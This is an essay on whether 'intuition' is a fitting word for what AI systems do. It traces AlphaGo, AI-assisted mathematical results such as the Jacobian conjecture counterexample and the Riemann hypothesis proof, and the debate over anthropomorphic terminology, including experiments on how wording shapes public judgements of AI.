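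The researchers also trained the network to prefer the moves that search had favoured, which improved its quick judgements and, in turn, later searches. Hinton expected in 1988 that long experience would let a network do more in a single settling, and the researchers designed AlphaGo Zero's training to do roughly that.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals rarely play this move so early, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and many people still cite the move as proof of machine intuition.

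David Silver, who led the project, later checked the program's records and found that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. That network had learned human intuition, but AlphaGo chose the move through search, helped by the value network's quick judgements of the positions that would follow. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely, and the program's play collapsed. A program that ignores most moves will sometimes miss an important one in this way. AlphaGo lost that game and won the match 4–1.

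### What mathematicians thought was missing

In mathematics, there are infinitely many possible next steps, and no score measures progress along the way. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI lacked a mathematical "sense of smell". He said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go and chess, had a sense of smell for positions, because it could tell good positions from bad ones without being able to explain why. He added that if an AI could tell in the same way which proof strategies were viable, it might start to compete with human mathematicians.

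Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to apply AlphaGo's division of labour to mathematics. The models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The method works only if a computer can score each attempt, and there is no obvious way to score a partial proof.

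In *Rethinking Mathematical Intuition in the Age of AI*, Kish Bar-On and Friedman (February 2026) argued that AI relocates mathematical intuition rather than abolishing it. Intuition used to be mainly a sense of what would turn out to be true or fruitful. With AI, they say, people can also use it to interpret and criticise a result that a machine has already produced.

In June, a test called First Proof gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published, so no model could have read the answers. The best system got six or seven right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Johannes Schmitt, whose team at ETH Zurich built that system, examined the four problems that none of the systems had solved. He found that on some of them the models never hit on one clever idea that the human solution needed,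 and on others they went in the right direction but couldn't complete the details, as Wang Fang (王方, 2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubted that these problems were harder than the rest and thought they were only further from the published literature in topic and approach.

### How the results of 2026 came about

Three weeks before First Proof announced its results, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.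 The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. On his account, the model took its tools from the literature but came up with the idea of using them here.

A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible near every point, which means that anyone who knows roughly where the starting point was can work it out exactly from the result. The conjecture was that such a map must be reversible as a whole, without that rough knowledge. The counterexample takes three numbers and sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody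 can tell from the result alone which was the starting point.

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who gave it to Claude Fable 5. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the model worked on it during the World Cup final. The answer was so easy to check that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, the day they say the answer was announced.

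Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks that brute force is highly unlikely to find such a map. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. For the map to work, about 1,300 coefficients of another polynomial all have to be zero at once.

Mathematicians explained the counterexample afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic is a product of three different linear factors, any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three starting points lead to the same result. But someone who knows roughly which factor it was can recover it exactly, provided that it doesn't also divide the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample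 needs. The problem must then be cut down to three dimensions, which works only for a particular kind of slice. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that slice works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, can explain which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients.

This is the backwards-working intuition that Kish Bar-On and Friedman described five months earlier. Their account does not settle what did the anticipating. The finished formula does not show how Fable found it, but luck is a poor explanation given Tao's count.

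The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to prove the whole hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day.

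*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and the model divided the work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right situation to carry them over. Then the model got ahead of him. The proof adapts an argument that Stepanov used to settle an analogue of the hypothesis. His argument counts certain zeros many times over, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The proof instead chains together many "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X of them. Alpöge says this is the line that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

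Good hunches tend to look like this in hindsight, surprising and then obvious. This account is also one person's recollection of a collaboration that produced far more than he could check by hand. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

### Patience or a sense of direction

AI systems can now try an enormous number of routes, so perhaps they succeed by Turing's patience alone. In September, OpenAI announced that its models had settled another famous problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents took part. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's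 origins had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

But 10,000 agents achieve less than one might expect. Suppose every step of an argument has 100 plausible continuations. A search 10,000 times larger then reaches only two steps further, because 100² = 10,000. If each agent can narrow the 100 continuations down to three good ones, the same increase takes the search more than eight steps further. On a long proof, the quality of the suggestions matters far more than the number of agents, and a system with no sense of which steps are promising would make almost no progress.

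A reasoning model doesn't have to choose an approach in a single forward pass. It can write down five approaches, compare them, spend an hour on one and drop it. Much of this is deliberation in the ordinary sense, and people do it too. But the model has to generate the approaches before it can compare them, and it does so with the same kind of forward pass that produces its quick answers. Similarly, a mathematician's candidates come to mind before the mathematician weighs them. When the model generates its candidates, it has intuition in the sense of a guide to search, as AlphaGo's policy network did.

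OpenAI released 706 results on a single day in October, but a list of successes could be flattering because it leaves out how often the suggestions were bad. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had named it in advance. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes this point about earlier results, saying one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

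Models are less impressive at judging which problems are within reach. Mowshowitz reports that Claude estimated a 0.05 percent chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Gómez-Serrano's team found that AlphaEvolve did better when they told it "You can do this", but the team doesn't know why. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credited the instruction not to give up. One possible reason is that what a model has read about a famous open problem describes failure, so it expects to fail. Human forecasters had read the same things, and Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

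### High-rank curves

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows more clearly what the machines did not contribute. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, all of which can be built from a few basic ones by drawing lines through known points. A curve's rank is roughly the number of basic solutions it needs. High ranks are very rare, and nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit.

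In 2006, Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28, a record that stood until he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), Klagsbrun had approached Elkies at a conference in 2019 and offered computing power and fast code. The research group Epoch AI then made rank 30 a challenge for AI. Its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* explains the hope that an AI would succeed "because of a useful new idea".

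In August 2026, Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found a curve of rank at least 30 and then one of rank at least 31. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed days for a search that had taken mathematicians years. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon. The page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent solutions, so anyone can check the result.

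The AI-assisted searches that took the record from 29 to 32 did not produce a useful new idea. Quanta Magazine reported in November, under the headline *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that the searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Such searches start with a family of curves that all have a fairly high rank, give each curve a quick score based on how many solutions it has in simpler number systems, and run heavy computation only on the best. The score has the same role as AlphaGo's policy network. Claude's contribution was to speed up the search of families that Elkies had already identified.

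That is weaker evidence of a missing ability than the headline suggests, because neither a person nor a model has much reason to look for a new idea while an old one still breaks records. But it does show that a spectacular result can come almost entirely from patience, so a record or a proof isn't by itself evidence of intuition.

### Prediction, definition or explanation

The claim that AI "has no intuition" has been a poor guide to what AI would be able to do. In 2025, Tao more carefully said only that AI lacked a sense of smell and could start to compete with mathematicians if it gained one. Within a year and a half, models were competing with them. People who concluded from the missing sense that hard, open-ended problems would stay out of reach for decades were wrong.

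If intuition by definition requires a conscious mathematician, no theorem can ever count against the claim that models lack it, but the claim also can't help predict which theorems a model will prove. Kish Bar-On and Friedman avoid this problem by defining mathematical intuition as a family of capacities for orienting oneself, evaluating moves and making results intelligible. By that definition, Claude did some of the orienting in the Riemann proof, but the work of making the result intelligible has barely begun. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

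People usually appeal to intuition after they know how a model did. When it misses the clever idea in a First Proof problem, they say it has no intuition, and when it finds the idea, they say it searched a great deal. This account fits either outcome, so it doesn't explain why a model succeeds or fails. Lauren Williams's suggestion is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If models' sense of where to look comes from what they have read, they should fail more often on problems whose solutions lie far from published work, whether or not people find those problems hard.

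These results hardly involve the faculty that Turing left out, the ability to pick interesting topics. Erdős, Riemann and Mathew chose the problems, and a model that chose good problems itself would provide a different kind of evidence.

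## The argument that the word misleads

Someone can accept that language models recognise patterns, answer hard questions at once and suggest promising proofs, and still wish people wouldn't call any of this intuition, because the word gives listeners the wrong idea. In the same way, the label "fruit drink" can mislead most buyers even if the bottle contains some fruit.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

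1. When people hear that someone has good intuition, they assume more than quick answers. They picture a person who has dealt with the real thing, bodily and often, who feels sure, and whose record has earned trust.
2. When they hear that a language model has good intuition, they assume much the same about the model.
3. Some of these assumptions are false of language models.
4. So the word gives people false beliefs about models and hides how models arrive at their answers.

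The argument holds if the word "intuition" suggests something different from what models have and listeners don't notice the difference, even if models have intuition in some sense.

### What academics mean by "intuition"

Claims about what people assume when they hear "intuition" can be partly checked against how people use the word. For *How Distinctive Is Philosophers' Intuition Talk?* (2015), the philosopher Andow searched transcripts of 160 British university lectures and 39 journal articles for "intuition", "intuitive" and related words.

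He analysed 25 uses from the lectures, and a single use could fall under more than one heading. In 13 of them, the speaker meant that a judgement took little reasoning or that an explanation was easy to follow. A statistics lecturer told students they should be "intuitively confident" that asking a thousand people how they voted gives a fair idea of the result. In seven, the speaker warned that intuition misleads. A meteorologist, for instance, said that wind increases with height and therefore decreases with pressure, which confuses people. Speakers treated being intuitive as a point in a claim's favour in only six uses.

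So the word does not always convey trust, at least in lectures. None of the themes Andow found in the lectures or the articles concerns a body or a feeling. In finance articles, a third of the uses referred to "the intuition" behind a result, meaning an example that helps the reader understand it.

However, most of these speakers and writers were calling a claim intuitive, not saying that somebody has intuition. The second use appeared mainly in psychology articles, where half of the uses referred to a faculty or capacity, nearly always of the people in the study. "GPT-4 has good intuition" also attributes a capacity, so it probably does carry human associations. The academics Andow studied are also a poor guide to how the general public uses the word. According to earlier work by Herman Cappelen that Andow summarises, people using everyday English mostly apply "intuitive" to things like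 operating systems, dance partnerships and chess playing. People don't think an intuitive operating system has hunches, so the word need not mislead listeners who know what the speaker means by it.

### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which made fun of three bad habits in his field. Ireson-Paine notes on a personal website that McDermott admitted to all three himself. One habit was naming parts of a program after mental abilities. Calling a routine SORT does no harm, because everyone knows what sorting is and can check whether the routine does it. But a researcher who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND was claiming success in advance, since nobody yet knew how to make a program understand anything. McDermott thought this would mislead many people, especially the researcher.

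He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. Alternatively, the name could state the researcher's theory. Someone who thinks that understanding is finding intersections in a network of nodes could call the loop NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and colleagues could then debate that theory. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes its title from McDermott's term for names like UNDERSTAND, connects them with the worry of another AI researcher, Philip Agre, that a field can overlook a useful technique because it looks like nothing new and celebrate a useless one because it comes with a good story.

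McDermott's complaint applies only partly to language models. People applied the word "intuition" to GPT-4 after seeing what it could do, rather than writing a routine called INTUITION into it, and this is roughly the order McDermott recommended. The complaint does fit when someone uses the word to explain a success. Saying that GPT-4 solves a problem without written steps because it has good intuition only renames the ability, as Molière's doctor does when he explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

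Researchers can also mislead themselves with words they did not invent. The AI researcher Alex Turner worries about "reward", which sounds like something a system wants, although in training it is a number that helps to determine how the weights change. Turner grants that people need some of these terms to communicate, but recommends replacing them at least in private thought. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms likening models to humans are becoming more common. They think these terms are often useful but can narrow what researchers try, for example by suggesting that a model has to reason in ordinary language. "Intuition" could narrow research in the same way. Someone who thought of a model's quick answer as a hunch would have little reason to test whether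 rows of dots before the answer improve it, as they do for some models.

### A narrow meaning and a rich one

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni argue that the field benefits from such words. They note that most words have several related meanings, usually harmlessly. They object when a speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, the audience understands it in its ordinary sense, and the speaker can claim to have meant only the technical one if anybody complains. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

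LaCroix and colleagues cite the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. Its researchers left open whether the network was really reasoning, but their title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues criticize such wording because the misreading is foreseeable and brings attention, funding and headlines, but they don't accuse every author who uses it of deceit. They also cite a 2018 New York Times article that said the chess program AlphaZero played "intuitively and beautifully". In their view, authors who add scare quotes or footnotes are still responsible for what readers come to believe.

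By this standard, the study of trap questions by Hagendorff and colleagues is a clear example. They write in the abstract that GPT-3's behaviour "strikingly resembles human-like intuition". Someone who reads only the abstract would miss their disclaimer at the end of the introduction, which says that they use such words for brevity and convenience and that AI "typically operates in fundamentally different ways" from people.

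The disclaimer also rules out one meaning of "intuition" without saying which meaning the paper intends, and the paper uses the word in two ways. It calls a response "intuitive" when it is the tempting wrong answer, such as ten cents for the ball, but it also says "well-developed intuition" lets a model give the right answer without written steps. In these terms, GPT-4 rarely answers intuitively because its intuition is so good. Psychologists have long used the word for both the skill and the error, but other readers would find this confusing.

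The word "intuition" was useful in the study, though. When a person solves a trap problem at once, psychologists take it as a sign of practice on similar problems. Hagendorff and colleagues asked whether this holds for models too, which led them to their experiment with solved examples. Researchers already knew that models learn from examples in the prompt, so the experiment did not depend on the comparison with people, but the comparison gave Hagendorff and colleagues a reason to run it.

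### What is false of a model

Of the four things listeners supposedly assume, only the body is plainly missing, and only from text-only models. Nobody knows whether models feel sure of anything. They have had plenty of practice, though with text rather than fires or patients, and how much trust they have earned varies by subject. A defender of the word could therefore argue that it misleads less than critics suppose.

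But listeners probably make another assumption that does more damage because they act on it. They will expect a model with good intuition to find easy what people find easy, coping well with everyday situations but needing pencil and paper for hard sums. Models that solve competition problems without written steps but lose count in a children's game do not fit that expectation. Listeners may also expect a model to hesitate when it is unsure, as people do, but its quick answers give no such sign.

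So the claim that the word "intuition" suggests something false still stands, and the best evidence for it does not involve consciousness. It is less clear how many listeners carry their assumptions over to models, and only experiments on listeners can settle that.

### Words that have moved

Murray Shanahan has made a related argument about the word "believes". In an earlier article he wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything", and many readers concluded that he thought models merely predict the next word and could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. He says he was writing about the use of words, and that it is sometimes inappropriate to apply "belief" to a model's statement even if it would be appropriate had a person said the same thing.

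For Shanahan, the "natural home" of the word "belief" is a situation where someone finds something out and then acts differently. For example, a person asked whether a pot is full can go and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. As engineers add abilities such as taking in images, searching the web or steering a robot, a system gets closer to that situation, and people can use the word with less caution.

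The word "intuition" might fit best in situations like the burning living room, where somebody who has handled many cases, and seen how each one turned out, senses what to do in a new one. AlphaGo is close to this in Go, because it played against itself and received the result of each game. A language model judging the wording of a contract is fairly close. The same model is much further away when it judges from a typed description whether a floor will hold. The need for caution with the word therefore depends on the subject as much as on the system.

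Words can take on new uses without misleading people, however. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and nobody today expects a computer's memory to hold personal experiences. Psychologists similarly extended their vocabulary to animals. When Hampton's monkeys declined memory tests, researchers could say that a monkey knows whether it remembers, because they had tied the phrase to something a monkey does. Even LaCroix and colleagues approve of some borrowed words, such as "reward", which computer scientists took from the study of animal behaviour. The resulting algorithms then helped neuroscientists explain what the brain's dopamine cells do.

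LaCroix and colleagues reply that in such cases the specialists who used the word knew its limits. When Darwin's "fitness" reached the public, many people took it as a judgment of human worth, with terrible consequences. Whether using a word in a new sense does harm seems to depend on whether listeners understand the new sense. People learned what a computer's memory does by using machines that behaved the same way every day. They have less chance to learn what a model's intuition is, because the next model will be good and bad at different things.

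### Predicting with mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" gives people a good reason to use mental words for machines. It means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. Someone playing against a chess program does much better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to study its circuits. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, extend the idea to language models. They argue that nobody can observe another person's understanding directly, and that people attribute it to one another because doing so lets them predict behaviour without knowing the biology. They would ask when it is reasonable to think of a model as understanding something, rather than whether its understanding is real.

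Shanahan accepts this way of talking in casual conversation. It is easier to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" than to describe which strings its weights predispose it to produce. People talk about watches and phones in the same way. He adds that such talk is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to try harder. That safeguard is weaker with language models, because people do ask them to try harder. It sometimes works, as it did when Gómez-Serrano's team told AlphaEvolve "You can do this".

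Describing a model as having "intuition" leads people to some correct predictions and some wrong ones. They will rightly expect that quick answers will improve with exposure to similar cases, that a strong familiar cue will sometimes override a relevant fact, and that a model may be unable to explain how it got an answer. They will be wrong about which tasks will be easy. The word also supports fewer predictions than "believes" does. Someone who hears that a shopkeeper believes it is Sunday can guess that the shop will stay shut, but someone who hears that a model has good intuition can guess very little until the speaker adds what the intuition is about.

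### What refusing the word can hide

People who object to describing models in human terms usually worry that it will lead others to overestimate the models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways that people can underestimate them.

One mistake is to take every failed test as proof that the ability is missing, when something else may have caused the failure. In a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, people beat language models at making a verb agree with a subject several clauses back. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen first showed models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than the people had faced.

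The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't reach it the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A system that looked up every sum in a giant table couldn't really add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. A system with a general method can add even if no person uses that method. The ability depends on how widely the method works. They treat human abilities as a good place to start looking, not as conditions that other systems must meet.

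They compare this second mistake to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which combines human-centred definitions with an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière gives the example of judges who expect near-perfect grammar from a network but overlook people's slips. The same unfairness can easily arise in debates about intuition, where critics tend to compare a model's quick answer with the hunch of an experienced doctor or nurse. They could also compare it with the answer of the majority who say that the ball costs ten cents, or with the judgement of the young Kahneman, who was wrongly sure he could spot good officers.

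All of this supports giving models credit for what they can do, but that doesn't require the word "intuition". Researchers can report that GPT-5.5 answers about half of the three-minute questions without written steps, and omitting the word leaves out no information about what the model can do. Saying that models have *no* intuition is riskier, because listeners draw conclusions from that too. Many people concluded from it that open-ended mathematics was safe from AI for decades.

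### "Autocomplete" and other plain words

People who avoid "intuition" often say "autocomplete" or "pattern matching" instead, but these terms aren't neutral. A phone's autocomplete offers the next word of a text message, and the comparison would not lead anyone to expect a language model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as one has. Lin points out that many dismissive slogans began as careful arguments about one feature of language models and turned into general theories of them. In his analysis, the term "autocomplete" leads people to mistake the training objective for a full description of a model and ignore what the model can do inside a system with tools.

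Such mistakes get into official rules. Two journal publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, state in their AI policies that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has in full or lacks altogether. He would ask which tasks are involved and how reliably the system does them. Van Dijk and colleagues add that playing down what models learn could discourage people from studying how they work.

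Longer, more literal descriptions can also go wrong, because they can contain a theory just as "intuition" does, and readers are less likely to notice it. LaCroix and colleagues offer researchers a table of replacement terms to use with journalists and officials. For "hallucination" they suggest output that diverges from the training distribution. Yet earlier in the paper they explain, more plausibly, that a model invents a citation because the text is statistically likely given its training. In their entry for "introspection" they state that a model does not access its own internal states, but Lindsey and others have been testing whether models do, with mixed results.

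The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell prefers the term "alien intelligence", which she also applies to babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The term is a useful reminder not to judge models by comparison with ourselves, but it may also lead people to imagine that models are beings with their own plans.

The argument against "intuition" therefore applies almost unchanged to "autocomplete", because each word suggests something false that listeners may believe. If the argument were a reason to ban words, hardly any would be left for talking about AI. Turner more or less accepts this, since his list of terms to beware of includes even "training" and "learning". For everyone else, the argument only makes sense as a way to compare the available wordings and choose the one that would leave a particular listener with the fewest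 false beliefs that matter.

### One sentence, four ways

Hagendorff and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-4 is a good sentence to try this on. They could have put it in at least four ways:

- Keeping the word: "GPT-4 has a well-developed intuition for trap questions."
- Qualifying it: "GPT-4 has something like 'intuition' for trap questions."
- Defining it: "GPT-4 has a well-developed intuition for trap questions, meaning that it solves most of them without written steps, probably because it has met many similar ones."
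- Describing the mechanism: "GPT-4 uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the likeliest tokens usually make up the correct answer."

The bare sentence is fine among psychologists who know the test. To anyone else, it suggests that GPT-4 is good at spotting trick questions in general, as a person who saw through 88 percent of such problems at a glance would be. The car wash question showed that better models than GPT-4 could fail a new kind of trick question.

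Qualifying the word is the most popular option and probably the worst. Readers who see it in quotation marks know that something is wrong with it but have to guess what. One reader will drop the idea that the model feels anything, and another will conclude that it doesn't really solve the problems. The author can later agree with either, which is the kind of retreat LaCroix and colleagues complain about.

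Critics usually ask for the mechanism. Here, though, the first half of the sentence is just as true of GPT-1, which could barely make sense of the questions. Only the second half, which reports a score, distinguishes GPT-4. A real account of the mechanism is worth having where one exists, as it does for how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but Hagendorff and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4. They could have reported just the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends this, with the researchers as the subject of the sentence, so they would say that they observed a program's outputs scoring about as high as people's, not that the program performs at a human level. In Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie admit that such rephrasing may feel awkward at first, but they expect people to get used to it because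 people learn their habits of speech from one another.

A bare result is hard to misread, but readers can't use it to predict how GPT-4 will do on the next problem. The definition helps them predict this because it explains the success and so suggests where it might end. The definition could also turn out to be wrong, if GPT-4 did equally well on traps unlike any it had met.

LaCroix and colleagues cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for turning an everyday word into a scientific one. The new meaning should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one. This definition does well on the first three but only partly meets the fourth, because it keeps what Simon meant by intuition and drops what Bengson means. Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method merely changes the subject, and a philosopher who thinks of intuitions as conscious seemings would say the same here. That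 philosopher can at least tell from the sentence that it is not about seemings.

Definitions get lost when other people repeat the claim. Lin cites research showing that news coverage amplifies the human-like language of computer science papers, and a journalist in a hurry will copy the word without its definition. So an author who wants to use "intuition" in a defined sense would do better to keep it out of the title and abstract. Hagendorff and colleagues could have left it out of their abstract and written that GPT-3 gives the same tempting wrong answers as people, only more often.

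## Whether such words change how people judge models

The argument against "intuition" assumes that using a human word for a model leads people to credit it with human traits. Several teams have tested this by describing the same system in different words to different people and comparing what they thought of it. They mostly used broader terms than "intuition", and wording alone usually made less difference than the argument would suggest.

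### How common human-like wording is

The best count comes from Ibrahim and Cheng, who adapted a measure called AnthroScore. It takes a sentence about a model, hides the words that name the model, and has a small language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

log (P("he" or "she") / P("it"))

so it is above zero when a human pronoun fits better than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as human-like if at least one of its sentences scored above zero.

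They applied this to over 200,000 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, a network or a model. The share of human-like abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers on LLMs, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. In a separate collection of more than 50,000 abstracts on language processing, it rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. The share was highest in research on interpreting models, on ethics and on dialogue systems, and lowest in older subjects such as syntax.

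The score measures whether a sentence describes the model as a character. Because it isn't based on particular words, it can't show how often researchers write "intuition", and it could miss a phrase such as "the hallucination rate fell".

Ibrahim and Cheng care less about the words than about five assumptions they think lie beneath them:

- Human-like methods are the best way for a model to do a task.
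- A safe model must reason explicitly about human values.
- Tests made for people are the right tests for models.
- A model that seems to flatter or deceive has the intentions a person would have.
- Using a model is like talking to a person.

For each assumption, Ibrahim and Cheng describe work that ignored it and made progress. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers, without requiring that people could follow each step. These examples show that the assumptions can limit research, but not that the words caused the assumptions. Ibrahim and Cheng call the terminology the tip of the iceberg, which suggests that a researcher could stop using a word but still hold the assumption behind it.

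### The same system in different words

In an experiment from before ChatGPT, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no description of any system. People rated artificial intelligence as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more capable than an algorithm or a statistical model. The choice of term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in ratings of human-likeness and 18 percent in ratings of capability.

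The researchers also asked participants whether the system would do 13 specific tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, better or worse than a person. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their answers. The researchers suspect that the comparison with a person led participants to group all the systems together as "not a human".

In a second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences in which a manager or a system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or rated call-centre staff from recordings. Overall, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", although it had sounded more capable in the first experiment. Of all the systems, people trusted the statistical model most to rate staff but least to assign work.

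The scenarios came from an earlier study by Lee, which found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with four other terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of term can determine whether a finding replicates. The choice of term can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used.

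Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied whole descriptions. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two sales pitches for each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Each of 954 people saw one product of a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and chose the one they would trust more. When asked about using the product themselves, people chose the one described in human-like terms 51 percent of the time, which isn't a significant preference.

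"Intuition" probably belongs with words such as "knows", "believes" and "decides", which present a machine as a thinker. In the first of a study's two rounds, pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants used such words, and people chose the human-like version 56.5 percent of the time. In the second round, pitches for tutoring and shopping apps used them instead, and the share fell to 49.8 percent. People still tended to prefer the human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants, which now used a different kind of human-like wording. The type of product therefore probably mattered more than the type of word.

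In a more recent test with much longer readings, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of news articles and explainers about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like language, and half had the same content in plain wording. For example, readers of the human-like version were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and readers of the plain version that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions such as who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace human workers.

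The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence of no effect. With the two technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect from changing the words while keeping the content, and the other was inconclusive. The warnings, by contrast, made readers much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one session was enough to change some opinions.

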